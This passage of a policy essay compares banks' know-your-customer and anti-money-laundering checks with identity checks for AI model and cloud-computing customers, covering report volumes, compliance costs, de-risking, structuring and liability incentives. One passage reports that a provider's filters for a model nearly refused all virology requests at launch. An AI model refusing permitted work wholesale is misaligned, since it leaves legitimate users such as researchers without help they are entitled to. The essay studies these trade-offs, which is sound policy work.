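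FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in its 2023 financial year, but how many of them help anyone is disputed. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. These banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 reports. Among the banks that tracked inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one. If that share held for all 640,000 reports, there was about one inquiry for every 625 alerts.

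The 4% probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, estimated that 72% of investigators at six agencies had used reports that banks file under anti-money-laundering law, including reports of large cash payments. The two figures are compatible, since many investigators may use the same small share of reports. Neither figure measures precision, the share of reports that describe actual crimes, because a report that nobody follows up may still describe one.

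Estimates of compliance costs also differ. Egan and Heim cite 2022 figures of $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has an interest in high estimates. The GAO counted a narrower set of direct costs at 11 US banks and found that they came to about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. If model providers' costs follow a similar pattern, strict rules would favour the biggest companies.

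Estimates suggest that authorities stop very little criminal money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze about 0.2% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, put confiscations at about 1.1% of criminal profits in the EU. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, argued in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what authorities recover.

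All of these percentages depend on a guess at the total amount of criminal money, which nobody can count. They also leave out crimes that people gave up because they couldn't safely bank the proceeds. Pol's comparison of costs with recoveries leaves out these crimes too, which is like judging a door lock by how many burglars it catches. Still, it is striking that nobody can show a large effect after decades of compulsory checks.

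FinCEN is reconsidering how much information banks should collect. In November 2026 it proposed changing how often banks must collect beneficial owners' details, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). It also withdrew a six-year-old plan to gather identity data on many more cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

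### De-risking

Banks sometimes avoid the cost of checking customers by closing a whole class of accounts, a practice called de-risking. Suppose a bank earns $300 a year from a small charity that sends money to Somalia, and the extra checks cost $2,000. The bank loses money on the account even if it is certain the charity is honest. Any risk of a fine gives it another reason to close the account.

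In February 2015, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of firms that Somali Americans used to send money home. The bank had handled most such transfers from the United States, and many families in Somalia depended on them for food and school fees. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of US non-profits that worked abroad also reported problems with banks, such as delayed transfers and closed accounts. In a 2023 strategy, the Treasury added small foreign banks to the list of those affected and identified profitability as the main reason banks drop such customers.

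De-risking can also defeat the purpose of the checks. People who lose a bank account may send cash with a traveller or use an unregistered money dealer, and investigators then have no record of the payment.

A model provider has the same incentive with cheap accounts. If a virologist pays $20 a month and a specialist's review of a flagged conversation costs $100, one review uses up five months' revenue. Refusing everyone's virology requests would be cheaper. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 came close to doing this at launch, though for other reasons.

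The GovAI proposal largely avoids this problem because the customers it covers spend so much. Even a $100,000 investigation would equal only 0.2% of a $50 million contract. The 2024 rule, by contrast, would have applied to customers who spent a few dollars, and a provider might have found it easier to stop serving some countries than to learn to verify their documents.

### Where model access resembles banking

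Criminals hide behind shell companies, much as distillers hide behind invented account holders. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how well identity checks prevent this in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies for clients in over 180 countries. Of the firms that replied, almost half didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Regulators could test cloud companies with false applications in the same way, and would learn more than they would from reading a provider's description of its procedures.

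Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners would help expose front companies. The register opened in January 2024, but FinCEN exempted US companies from it in March 2025. Cloud companies now have less information to verify who owns or controls an American shell company.

Both industries also have customers who split their activity to stay below a limit. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people began to spread deposits over several days or accounts, which Congress then made a crime. Account networks split their requests to model providers in the same way. Banks look for deposits just under a published figure, but a provider has to find accounts that may each send only six requests a day.

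When a US bank handles payments for a foreign bank, it serves that bank's customers without having met them, so regulators expect it to examine the foreign bank's checks on its customers. The 2024 rule would have applied this idea to foreign resellers of cloud computing. The approach suits resellers that have a contract and a reputation to protect, but a proxy service that buys access with stolen cards won't provide the required information.

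Liability may matter most for honest users. US law protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicions they report, while failing to report can bring very large penalties. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored. Suppose a report costs $100 to write and a missed criminal brings a $1 million fine. The bank then saves money on average by reporting any customer with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a criminal, even though nearly all such customers are honest.

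In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts described how banks report so much when fines are too high that investigators can no longer pick out the cases that matter. AI companies would have the same incentive under a law that fined them for every misuser they missed but not for wrongly banning customers.

### Where the comparison fails

The sender's bank and the recipient's bank in a payment each know their own customer, so investigators can combine the two records and trace where the money went next. A model provider has no counterpart that knows how its answers were used. Cloud companies fall between banks and model providers because they can at least see how many chips a customer uses and how the chips are connected.

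Banks also have a legal definition of what they are looking for. Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crimes that the law lists, such as fraud or drug trafficking, though reviewers may struggle to prove the crime. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, don't share a definition of forbidden distillation, and dual-use biology may be harmful without breaking any law.

Mistakes are easier to undo in banking too. A bank can freeze money while it investigates and release it if the customer is honest, but a model provider can't take back an answer that a distiller has already stored.

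Banks have clearer legal protection than cloud companies when they share information about customers. Since 2001, US law has shielded banks from liability for telling one another about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to share information to catch customers who split orders between them, but warned that antitrust law might hinder this. Model providers that want to pool records of suspected distillers have much the same problem.

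### The case for checks that seldom detect

Defenders of KYC reply that its purpose was always both to catch criminals at the bank counter and to give investigators records they can use later, when a crime has come to light some other way. Criminal investigators at the US tax service reported that in about 87% of the cases they recommended for prosecution between 2021 and 2023, the main suspect was the subject of a report from a bank or similar business. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because banks file more than 20 million reports of large cash transactions a year, and many honest business owners appear in them. The figure also doesn't show how many cases would have failed without the reports.

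The argument is stronger for buyers of frontier-scale computing, because there are few of them and they sign contracts and make repeat purchases. Even if the checks never exposed an impostor, the government would know whom to contact when a model turned out to be dangerous, and the cloud company could stop the next training run. For a model provider, the record helps only if the customer on file is the person who used the account.

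Deterrence is harder to establish. An identity check makes an offender buy a false identity, find a middleman or set up a company, all of which cost money and can leave traces. That may deter crypto-miners, who earn about a cent per account, but it would matter much less to a large AI company or to a government that can issue real passports.

A provider could test whether identity checks deter misuse by requiring them for a random half of new accounts and comparing how much misuse it later found in each half. It would also need to count the honest applicants who gave up because of the checks. Lower misuse in the checked half might only mean that offenders had moved to a provider without such checks.
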